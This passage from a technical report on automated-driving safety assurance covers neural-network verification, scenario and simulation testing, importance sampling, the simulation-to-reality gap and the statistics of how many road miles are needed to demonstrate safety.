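A poor detector can still have a low calibration error. For example, a detector that reports a confidence of 0.5 every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. As with miss rates, testers should calculate the error separately for each group and condition. Calibration can't replace a limit on missed pedestrians, because it covers only objects that the network reports. If the network misses a child completely, there is no confidence value to check.

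### Proving a bound, step by step

Formal verification uses a mathematical argument to cover a whole region of inputs at once. Parameshwaran and Wang write the property to prove as

x ∈ X ⟹ F(x) ∈ A

where X is the set of inputs, F is the network and A is the set of acceptable outputs. A tool has to show that the smallest and largest outputs over X both lie within A.

Take a toy braking network with two inputs. x₁ measures how much an object looks like a person, and x₂ how much of it is hidden. The car brakes if the score reaches 1. The network has two intermediate units and one output:

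h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − 0.5h₂

The aim is to prove that the car brakes whenever x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.0 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4.

1. The expression 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 1.2. It is largest when x₁ is 1.0 and x₂ is 0, which gives 2.0. So h₁ lies between 1.2 and 2.0.
2. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Since the unit replaces negative values with 0, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
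3. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and at most 2.0.

The car brakes for every input in the region, and there are infinitely many of them.

But this lower bound is below the true minimum of 1.1, because step 3 combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.8, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.0, and x₁ can't be both. If the car braked only at scores of 1.05 or more, the calculation would fail to prove the property, even though it is true. Splitting the region in two raises the bound enough to prove it. For x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9, h₂ is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05. For x₁ between 0.9 and 1.0, h₁ is at least 1.4, so the score is at least 1.2.

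In a large network, this pessimism builds up from layer to layer. Better tools track how each unit depends on the inputs instead of recording only its smallest and largest values, but they take longer. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a simulated braking system. Plain intervals took 0.13 seconds per set of starting conditions, and the calculated range for the safety margin was 1.96 wide on average. A method that tracked dependence took 1.85 seconds and narrowed the range to 0.62. A more exact version narrowed it to 0.23 but took 98 seconds.

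### What the tools could prove in 2026

The annual competition gives every tool the same problems and a time limit. Seven tools appear in the 2025 results of Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 13 competed in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. These are some of its results:

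| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten rules about the advice | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 proved, 6 undecided |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |
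| German traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same sign after small pixel changes | 36 disproved, 9 undecided |

When researchers introduced the aircraft problems, some took days to solve and others remained unsolved. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools settled every property of the largest network in the table but proved none for the much smaller sign classifiers. The lack of proofs for the sign classifiers is due more to their fragility than to weak tools, because at least 36 of the 45 sign properties were false and no tool can prove a false property.

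Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the verification tool could prove its answer correct and stable for 66.0%. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

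The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Wrong proofs are particularly hard to catch. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about one type of image classifier, while the winner reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers of those problems had already removed every case where their own attack had found one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs that others can check, but regard this as a longer-term goal.

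### Controllers that drive from camera images

For a driving controller, the property that matters usually concerns the car's movement, for example that it stops before reaching an obstacle. This is hard to prove when the controller relies on a camera, because no equation gives the exact image the camera will record from a given position. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also points out that safety is difficult to define in terms of pixels.

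Researchers get around this by training a second network to generate the images. Parameshwaran and Wang compress driving images into a few numbers and group these by driving action, such as turning left. They connect the image generator to the controller and use α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that every image generated from the "left" group leads to a left turn.

Geng and colleagues verify a whole sequence of actions. Their controller has only about 37,000 weights and turns a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image into a brake command. An image generator draws the view from the car's distance and speed, the controller brakes, and the equations of motion give the next distance and speed. They use a tool to repeat this for 20 steps, or 2 seconds, and try to prove that the car never hits the stationary vehicle ahead and stops close enough behind it.

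The starting conditions covered distances of 6 to 8 metres, speeds of 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and a range of braking strengths. After 800 seconds of computing, the best method had proved either that the car would meet the property or that it would not for 44% of these conditions. It left 56% undecided, compared with 89% for the plain interval method. On average, about three-quarters of the pessimism in the braking calculation came from the images and the controller rather than from the equations of motion.

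This approach can therefore barely handle a small controller on an almost empty simulated road. Geng and colleagues also state that their proofs apply only to the system with generated images, not to the real one. The car's simulated path with these images differed by about 4% of the range of each variable from its path with the simulator's own camera, which is itself an imitation of a real one.

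### What a proof establishes

A correct proof is stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, but only for the stated property and the stated inputs. A proof that a network still detects a cyclist in one photograph when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 doesn't cover the same cyclist in low sun, where many pixels change by far more. Repeating the proof for 1,000 photographs covers only those photographs and slight variations of them, and an image of the next cyclist will almost certainly differ from all of them by more than that.

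Proofs are more valuable when a network has few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The aircraft network has five, so a tool can examine wide ranges of positions and speeds. A car's learned speed controller might be similar if its only inputs are the gap to the vehicle ahead, the car's speed and the road gradient. Its developer could prove that it never accelerates when the gap is below a certain limit, but the proof would still depend on another component measuring the gap correctly.

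The network that the tool checks must also match the one in the car. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Compressing a network also changes its weights. In the 2026 competition, rounding led tools to contradict each other. The winner settled all 50 problems about an adaptive cruise control by proving 34 properties and disproving 16, but two other tools disproved 17, so at least one property was both proved and disproved. The rules allow this when a counterexample is so close to the limit that rounding could determine whether it violates the property. A developer can avoid such cases by proving a slightly stricter property than the car needs.

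*Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning software, points out that analysing the model alone cannot assure safety, because harm arises when the software interacts with its surroundings. A car can still brake too late even if its network passes every test in this section.

### Should a network have to be interpretable?

Otte argues for interpretable models because people can judge a readable rule even where they have no data. An engineer can follow each branch of a small decision tree and test it separately. Reading a model can also reveal that it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a detector might recognise road workers by the traffic cones around them, and it would pass any test in which the cones were always there.

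People can read only small models, and small models are poorly suited to camera images. A strict requirement for readable models could lead developers to choose a detector that engineers understand but that misses more pedestrians. Readable rules can also be wrong without anyone noticing, just as a written definition of a pedestrian can leave out toddlers.

Testers can also keep the complex network and investigate what it responds to. Geng and colleagues slide a blank patch across an image and measure how much the brake command changes at each position. They use this to identify which parts of the picture their image generator must draw accurately, but a tester could use it to check whether the network brakes for the wrong reasons. If covering a roadside sign changed the command much more than covering the car ahead, the controller would need more work. The method examines one image at a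 time, though, and the network may be reacting to the strange patch itself.

Requiring interpretable models seems reasonable where a function has few inputs and a simple model performs about as well as a complex one, as may be true of an airbag trigger or a clutch. For camera perception, the stronger requirement is good test results for each type of road user and condition, along with intermediate outputs that a person can check. Explanations of individual decisions can help find faults, but a plausible explanation shouldn't replace any of those tests.

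## Testing driving behaviour in scenarios and simulation

Testers also have to put the complete driving system in real or simulated traffic and see what the car does. They organise these tests around *scenarios*, which describe the road, the weather and light, the other road users, and how those road users behave over time. "A cyclist swerves around a parked van on a wet street at dusk" is a scenario in outline, and it becomes a test once testers specify the speeds, distances and timing.

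### Varying a scenario

In a cut-in, another car changes lanes just ahead of the car under test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, turned this manoeuvre into a set of test cases at the University of Michigan. They treat the car under test as a black box and let it choose its own speed. The other car changes lanes at a constant speed along a fixed curve, so the only remaining parameters are the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the lane change begins. For example, a cut-in is harmless if the gap is 40 metres and the other car is pulling away, but nearly a crash if the gap is 8 metres and the other car is 10 metres per second slower.

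Each added parameter, such as road curvature or tyre grip, multiplies the number of possible cases, so testers have to choose which to use. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to see which combinations of parameters occur. For each possible case, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with how hard people had braked after real cut-ins. They classed a case as high-risk if it required braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses, and left it out as infeasible if it required harder braking than any driver had managed.

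The 36 test cases were sampled most densely in the high-risk range. Each was run three times because driving software doesn't always react the same way. A collision in any run fails the whole scenario.

The researchers prepared 14 scenarios like this and ran them in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. Autoware passed 6, including the cut-in. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it collided in 79% of cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The researchers had given the software the exact positions of everyone around the car, so these crashes must have come from faults in prediction, planning or control rather than missed detections.

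### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show the situations in which people get hurt. Liu and colleagues chose their scenarios to include every type of multi-vehicle collision in local statistics, along with crashes involving pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. But the records mostly describe mistakes made by human drivers, and software may make different ones.

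Recordings of ordinary traffic provide realistic gaps and speeds and show how often each combination occurs, but they contain very few crashes. Experts can add some of the missing scenarios by working from the hazard analysis. An engineer who knows that a camera performs badly in low sun can write a scenario in which a cyclist approaches with the setting sun behind them, even if nobody has recorded one. But experts can only write scenarios for dangers they have thought of.

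A collection of scenarios also needs plenty of routine driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A collection containing only rare events, such as falling trees or escaped horses, would miss most of these crashes.

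### Simulation, test track and public road

Simulation is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Testers can run thousands of cases in parallel and repeat them after every software change. But everything in a simulator is a model, including the tyres, the rain and the other drivers.

Testers can replace some of these models with real equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's own computer runs the software while a simulator provides its inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives among virtual traffic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared these kinds of testing using a small-scale vehicle. Pure software simulation underestimated the vehicle's braking distance by 12% and the radius of its left turns by 45%. The steering error disappeared with the real vehicle in the loop, because real wheels did the turning. Results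 from a small-scale vehicle are weak evidence about full-size cars, but errors of this kind matter at any size, because a simulated car that stops in too short a distance may avoid a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

A test track adds real brakes, sensors and road surfaces, and the testers still control what happens. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on low robotic platforms, which a car can drive over without damaging them. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with an oncoming car turning left and five with a child crossing the road. Ten cases are far too few to judge the car. The researchers wanted only to show that outsiders can test a commercial vehicle this way.

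Public roads are the only test setting where the car meets traffic that nobody has modelled or staged. Road driving can therefore reveal situations that the other tests left out, but dangerous events are rare there, and they also put the public at risk.

### Measures of danger

Testers score each run with measures of danger, because counting only crashes would miss near-crashes. *Deep Learning Serves Traffic Safety Analysis* (2022) groups these measures into those based on time, distance and deceleration.

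Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most widely used measure. Situations with the same TTC can be unequally dangerous. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds. A car 40 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second has the same TTC but has to brake much harder.

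Required braking distinguishes between the two:

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

The slower car must brake at 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s² and the faster one at 20² ÷ 80 = 5 m/s². The formula holds only if the lorry keeps its speed and the car brakes at once. If the software takes half a second to react, the faster car uses up 10 metres of its gap and must then brake at 6.7 m/s². The formula also leaves out grip, and on ice even 2.5 m/s² may be impossible.

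Post-encroachment time (PET) is a suitable measure when two road users' paths cross. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the time between one road user leaving a conflict area and another entering it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car drives through the same spot 0.6 seconds later, the PET is 0.6 seconds.

Each measure misses dangers that another can detect:

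| Situation | TTC | Required braking | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car follows 6 metres behind another, both at 30 metres per second | No warning, because the gap isn't closing | 0 | Rarely used for following |
| Car crosses a pedestrian's path 0.6 seconds after the pedestrian has left it | No warning if the predicted movements never coincide | 0 | 0.6 seconds |
| Car makes an emergency stop 30 centimetres from a pedestrian and waits 4 seconds | Very short just before the stop | High | More than 4 seconds, which looks safe |

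For the first case, testers can use time headway, the time the car needs to reach the position of the vehicle ahead. Here it is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 seconds, which is far too short.

Autoware's results show why these measures are useful. At the marked crossing, it passed because none of its 150 runs ended in a collision, yet in six of them it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left. It also overreacted to the other vehicle in 81% of cut-in cases. Like ghost braking, such overreactions can cause crashes.

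### Sampling rare events more often

A realistic simulation is mostly uneventful. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 with another car involves an aggressive cut-in, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those encounters and no others. It crashes once in 100,000 encounters on average, so testers would have to simulate about that many to see a single crash.

*Importance sampling* speeds this up by making the dangerous events common and then correcting the result. Each run gets a weight:

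weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the test

Suppose the testers make half of all encounters aggressive cut-ins. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 encounters there will be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The raw crash rate of 5% says little about real traffic, but the weighted rate is

50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. The testers needed 1,000 encounters and saw 50 crashes they could study.

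The correction depends on accurate probabilities. If aggressive cut-ins actually happen once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is ten times too low. The testers must also know roughly which encounters are dangerous. An ordinary encounter in this test has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one of them would raise the estimate about 200-fold. If the test leaves out a dangerous event, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

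### The 2023 *Nature* study

Researchers had already used importance sampling for short manoeuvres with a few vehicles, but long drives in dense traffic are harder. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the simulated drivers' choices. If 1,000 successive choices each had a weight of 0.9, the product would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. The weights of different runs would vary so much that a handful of runs would dominate the estimate.

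Feng, Sun and colleagues published a solution in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulation, the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all the time, following a model built from recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that a chosen car makes a dangerous move. Most of the cars' choices are therefore unaltered and keep a weight of 1 in the final crash estimate. Reinforcement learning trains the network to decide when to intervene, rewarding it for making that estimate more precise.

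Ordinary reinforcement learning did not work, because nearly all the training data showed uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment without a realistic prospect of a crash and joined the rest together. Mcity, the university's test centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. In a preliminary experiment, where the only goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

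In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6 million runs in natural traffic and once in 300 runs in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

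They also drove a real car, running an earlier version of Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that reaching it in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many.

One of their failed experiments shows that a test can produce many crashes and still make a car look too safe. When they trained the network in a more usual way, the raw crash rate rose during training, so the test appeared to be getting tougher, but the weighted result underestimated the car's true crash rate.

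The study has two larger limits. It varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. The speed-up also only shortens the time needed to estimate the traffic model's crash rate, so that rate will still be unrealistic if the model's drivers are.

### From single manoeuvres to whole trips

Liu and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the *Nature* study, have since applied the approach to whole laps of a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. They first checked the traffic model against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar.

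Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps. Its estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, so its crash rate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The estimate also excludes crashes caused by missed detections, because the testers again supplied exact positions.

The laps revealed faults that a list of fixed scenarios would probably have missed. At one roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a new path around a car that was edging in, but only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car approaching a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

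### Why an end-to-end system needs a closed loop

In an *open-loop* test, the system plans a path from recorded images, but the car doesn't follow it, so the next image is the same whatever the system decided. Testers usually compare each plan with what the human driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out the plan, and the next image depends on its new position.

Suppose a system drifts 5 centimetres to the left every half second. In an open-loop test, each new image is taken from the human driver's path, so the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, uncorrected drift puts the car a metre off course after ten seconds, and its cameras capture the road from an angle that may never have appeared in its training data. A good system would correct the drift, but only a closed-loop test can show whether it does. Open-loop tests can also penalise safe driving, such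 as passing a parked van on a different path from the human driver's.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving for the type of planner now most common in end-to-end systems. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared simulations in which other road users followed fixed paths with simulations in which they reacted. At intersections, the correlation between the two was only 0.43 for how often time to collision (TTC) fell below one second. The simpler fixed-path simulations therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the more realistic ones.

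Testers can run a modular planner in closed-loop simulation by updating a list of objects as the car moves, but an end-to-end system needs new camera images, which are much harder to produce.

### Simulators that generate images

Testers can produce simulated camera images by rebuilding a recorded street in three dimensions and rendering it from the car's new position. This works well near the recorded path, but anything hidden from the original cameras is missing. Testers can also use a generative simulator, often called a world model, which is a neural network trained on video to produce plausible images. It can add events that nobody filmed. For example, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the electronics and car company Xiaomi, shows a horse appearing in a city street and rocks falling onto a mountain road.

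*HelloWorld* (2026) describes such a loop, in which the world model generates the camera views, the driving model plans a path from them, and the world model generates the next views along that path. As the car leaves the recorded route, both models move away from recorded data, with the driving model reacting to generated images and the world model building on its own earlier output. If the car then swerves, testers have to find out whether it drove badly or responded sensibly to a distorted image.

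*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) runs the same driving model in a generative simulator and a reconstruction-based one, with the same traffic, physics and starting conditions, so any difference in driving must come from the images. However, the model can drive the same way in both simulators even if neither represents the real road accurately.

The training data also limit what a generative simulator can reproduce well. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that 97.7% of its driving clips show few people or none, so the model learned from far less data about crowded crossings outside schools than about empty avenues.

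### How closely simulated results match the road

A simulator creates false confidence if the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, and a false alarm if the reverse happens. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem and sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. They warn that more realistic images don't by themselves make test verdicts more reliable. Such images may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash.

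Evidence suggests that driving systems make similar plans from simulated and real images. *RealEngine* (2025) found that planning scores on real and simulated sensor data differed by about 1%. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. These comparisons used recorded frames, so they don't show whether errors build up once the car follows its own plan. The 1% of frames in which the decision differed also matter more if they come mostly from the hardest scenes.

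Luo and colleagues compared actual driving. They used the same driving software on real roads and in a reconstruction-based simulator, and measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. For both, the correlation between road and simulator was above 0.9. They then used the simulator to sharpen the road results. In its simplest form, the method is

estimate = average of (real − simulated) over paired drives + average of simulated over extra drives

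Suppose the nearest vehicle was 10.0 metres away on average in 100 real drives, and 10.8 metres away in simulations of the same drives. In 1,000 further simulated drives, the average was 10.3 metres. The simulator overstates the distance by 0.8 metres, so the estimated real-world average is 10.3 − 0.8 = 9.5 metres. This is lower than 10.0 because the nearest vehicle happened to be farther away than usual in the 100 real drives.

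Combining 138 real drives with simulation estimated the nearest distance at intersections as precisely as 807 real drives alone. The gain depends entirely on the correlation between simulated and real results. In a similar experiment with a four-legged robot, that correlation was only 0.07, and the basic method gave almost no benefit. Luo and colleagues also point out that the method estimates averages, whereas safety depends heavily on rare extremes.

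*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* tests whether a generative simulator can correctly rank versions of driving software. In tests of hazardous lane changes and late braking, six versions of a driving model ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real vehicles, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 and 0.84. This is useful for a developer choosing between versions, but six is a small sample. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a measured correlation of 0.84 from six points is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.98. A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the best version is safe enough.

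Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail. The following figures are invented:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 88 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 6 |

The verdicts agree in 94 of 100 scenarios, but the simulator missed four of the ten scenarios that the car actually failed. Those missed failures matter more for safety than the overall agreement. Results like these hold only for the conditions that the testers compared. A June 2026 proposal for the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

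### Training for the test

If a manufacturer knows the scenarios in advance, its developers can tune the software until it passes them, perhaps without making it any better at driving. The International Transport Forum therefore recommends that authorities keep updating their scenarios and randomise them. In the cut-in test, they could publish the range of gaps and speeds but pick the actual values at random on the day of the test, so developers would have to prepare for the whole range.

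Randomising the numbers in a scenario doesn't help if the software has learned to recognise the type of scenario. *Fail2Drive* (2026) addresses this with pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a kind of change that was absent from the system's training. If a system passes the familiar version and fails the other, it has probably learned the scenario rather than the skill. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its scores carry over to real roads, though an authority could use the same design on a track.

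### Unrealistic road users

The easiest way to simulate other road users is to replay their recorded movements, as *Beyond the Benchmark* does. This becomes unrealistic once the car under test behaves differently from the car in the recording. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replays can also hide danger. A cyclist who waited in the recording because the original car was going fast might have pulled out in front of a slower one.

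Simulated drivers who react can be unrealistic in other ways. Drivers who are always polite create false confidence in the car, while drivers who attack it from all sides cause crashes that no driver could have avoided. Models trained to predict ordinary traffic tend to produce polite drivers. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that a standard predictor kept only the six most likely movements it had learned, which left rare and dangerous ones underrepresented.

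Crash data can make these rare movements more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the simulated scene and uses them to guide the other road users. It divides a crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, makes an emergency response and collides. A simulated driver who begins a careless lane change should therefore try to correct it after noticing the other car. Without that correction, the car under test would face a harder task than it would on the road.

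### Coverage and exposure

Developers sometimes report coverage, such as the number of scenarios tested or the share passed. These figures can be misleading because they give every scenario equal weight. Suppose two systems each pass 98 of 100 scenarios and always crash in the other two. Each of system A's failing scenarios occurs once in 100,000 miles, while each of system B's occurs once in 100 million miles. System A crashes 1,000 times as often as system B, despite having the same pass rate.

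A better summary weights each scenario by how often it occurs and how much harm would follow:

risk per mile = Σ (encounters per mile × probability of a crash × expected harm)

The 63.3% figure from Washtenaw County is the share of local crashes that belong to the same broad types as the chosen scenarios. Handling 36 cut-ins does not show that a car would avoid every sideswipe in the county.

Exposure is hard to measure, partly because it depends on how the car drives. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will experience dangerous cut-ins more often, and one that leaves a large gap ahead may too. The frequency of cut-ins in recordings of human drivers could therefore be wrong for an automated car. Simulating whole trips avoids this problem, because the car's driving determines which situations it gets into. The accuracy of the resulting frequencies still depends on how realistically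 the simulated drivers respond to the car.

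## Working out how much road driving is enough evidence

Driving on real roads avoids the need to simulate other people, but deaths are so rare that a small fleet can go years without one even if it is more dangerous than human drivers. A short calculation shows how far the fleet must drive without a death for its record to be useful evidence of safety, provided the software doesn't change.

### Driving without a death

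Suppose every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, whatever happened in earlier miles. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below r need a distance at which a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

To rule out a rate of one death per million miles, a car therefore has to drive about 3 million miles without one.

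Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to US roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. The death rate there was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the 2022 rate as 1.34, which reduces the distance to 224 million miles because a higher human rate is easier to beat.

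More frequent events require far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, again assuming that none occur during the test.

### Deaths during the test

If one death occurs, the testers need a distance at which a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. Writing m for rn, the number of deaths expected at the human rate, they solve

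e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m = 4.74. The distance rises by more than half, and it keeps rising with each further death.

| Deaths during the test | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

As with any other limit, testers must choose the permitted number of deaths before they start.

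Even a car five times as safe as human drivers has only a 55% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. It has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in 578 million miles.

Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. If h is the human rate and c is the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − c))²

The first number sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the car an 80% chance of passing. A car that is 20% safer than people would need to drive about 11 billion miles. One that is 5% safer would need 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. These figures treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

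### What assessors knew before the test

A confidence of 95% means that a car with an unacceptable death rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe enough. The calculation doesn't include what the developer has learned from simulation, track tests and checks on the software.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge by using Bayes' theorem. An assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal ε, such as a hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor doesn't have to say how likely every other rate is. Zhao and colleagues consider all the possibilities that fit the stated belief and use the one that gives the lowest final confidence. If nobody dies, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or is only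 just worse than the acceptable limit p. After n miles, the confidence that it is within the limit is

θe^(−εn) ÷ ( θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) )

With the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Initial belief that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
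| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Raising the assessor's initial belief from 50% to 90% cuts the driving required by about 200 million miles, so that belief needs as much scrutiny as the driving record. A researcher who co-wrote this work repeated the warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, and added that strong claims remain hard to prove.

The method can also be stricter than Kalra and Paddock's. For example, an assessor might start out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, and allow that it could be so safe that it causes only one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If a death then occurs, the worst case is that any car meeting the goal would be that safe, which makes the death strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the simpler calculation.

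Assessors can require less evidence at first if they consider safety only over a short period ahead. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft, where tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. The authority needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation, and it can use the record from those months to justify the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, consider this approach for automated vehicles, because proving safety by statistics alone is impractical. Each period relies on the record of earlier ones, so it matters whether that record is still valid evidence after the software changes.

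### What a software update does to the record

A strict assessor would treat an updated car as a new car, so the updated version would need to drive 275 million miles of its own, however well the old version had driven.

Other assessors might accept part of the old record if they had good reason to think the update had not made the car worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues developed a conservative Bayesian method for such cases in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. A simplified calculation shows how much the old record can reduce the new driving needed.

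Suppose each version is either good, with a hundredth of the human death rate, or bad, with a rate just above the human one. The old version started at 50% and reached 95% after 273 million miles without a death. The assessor is 90% sure that the update would leave a good version good, and assumes that it would not repair a bad one. The new version therefore starts at

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

and needs another 108 million miles without a death to get back to 95%. If the assessor is 99% sure about the update, 17 million miles are enough.

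Miles driven by the old version can't remove doubts about the update. Even if the old version were certain to be good, an assessor who was 90% sure of the update would still want 69 million miles of driving with it.

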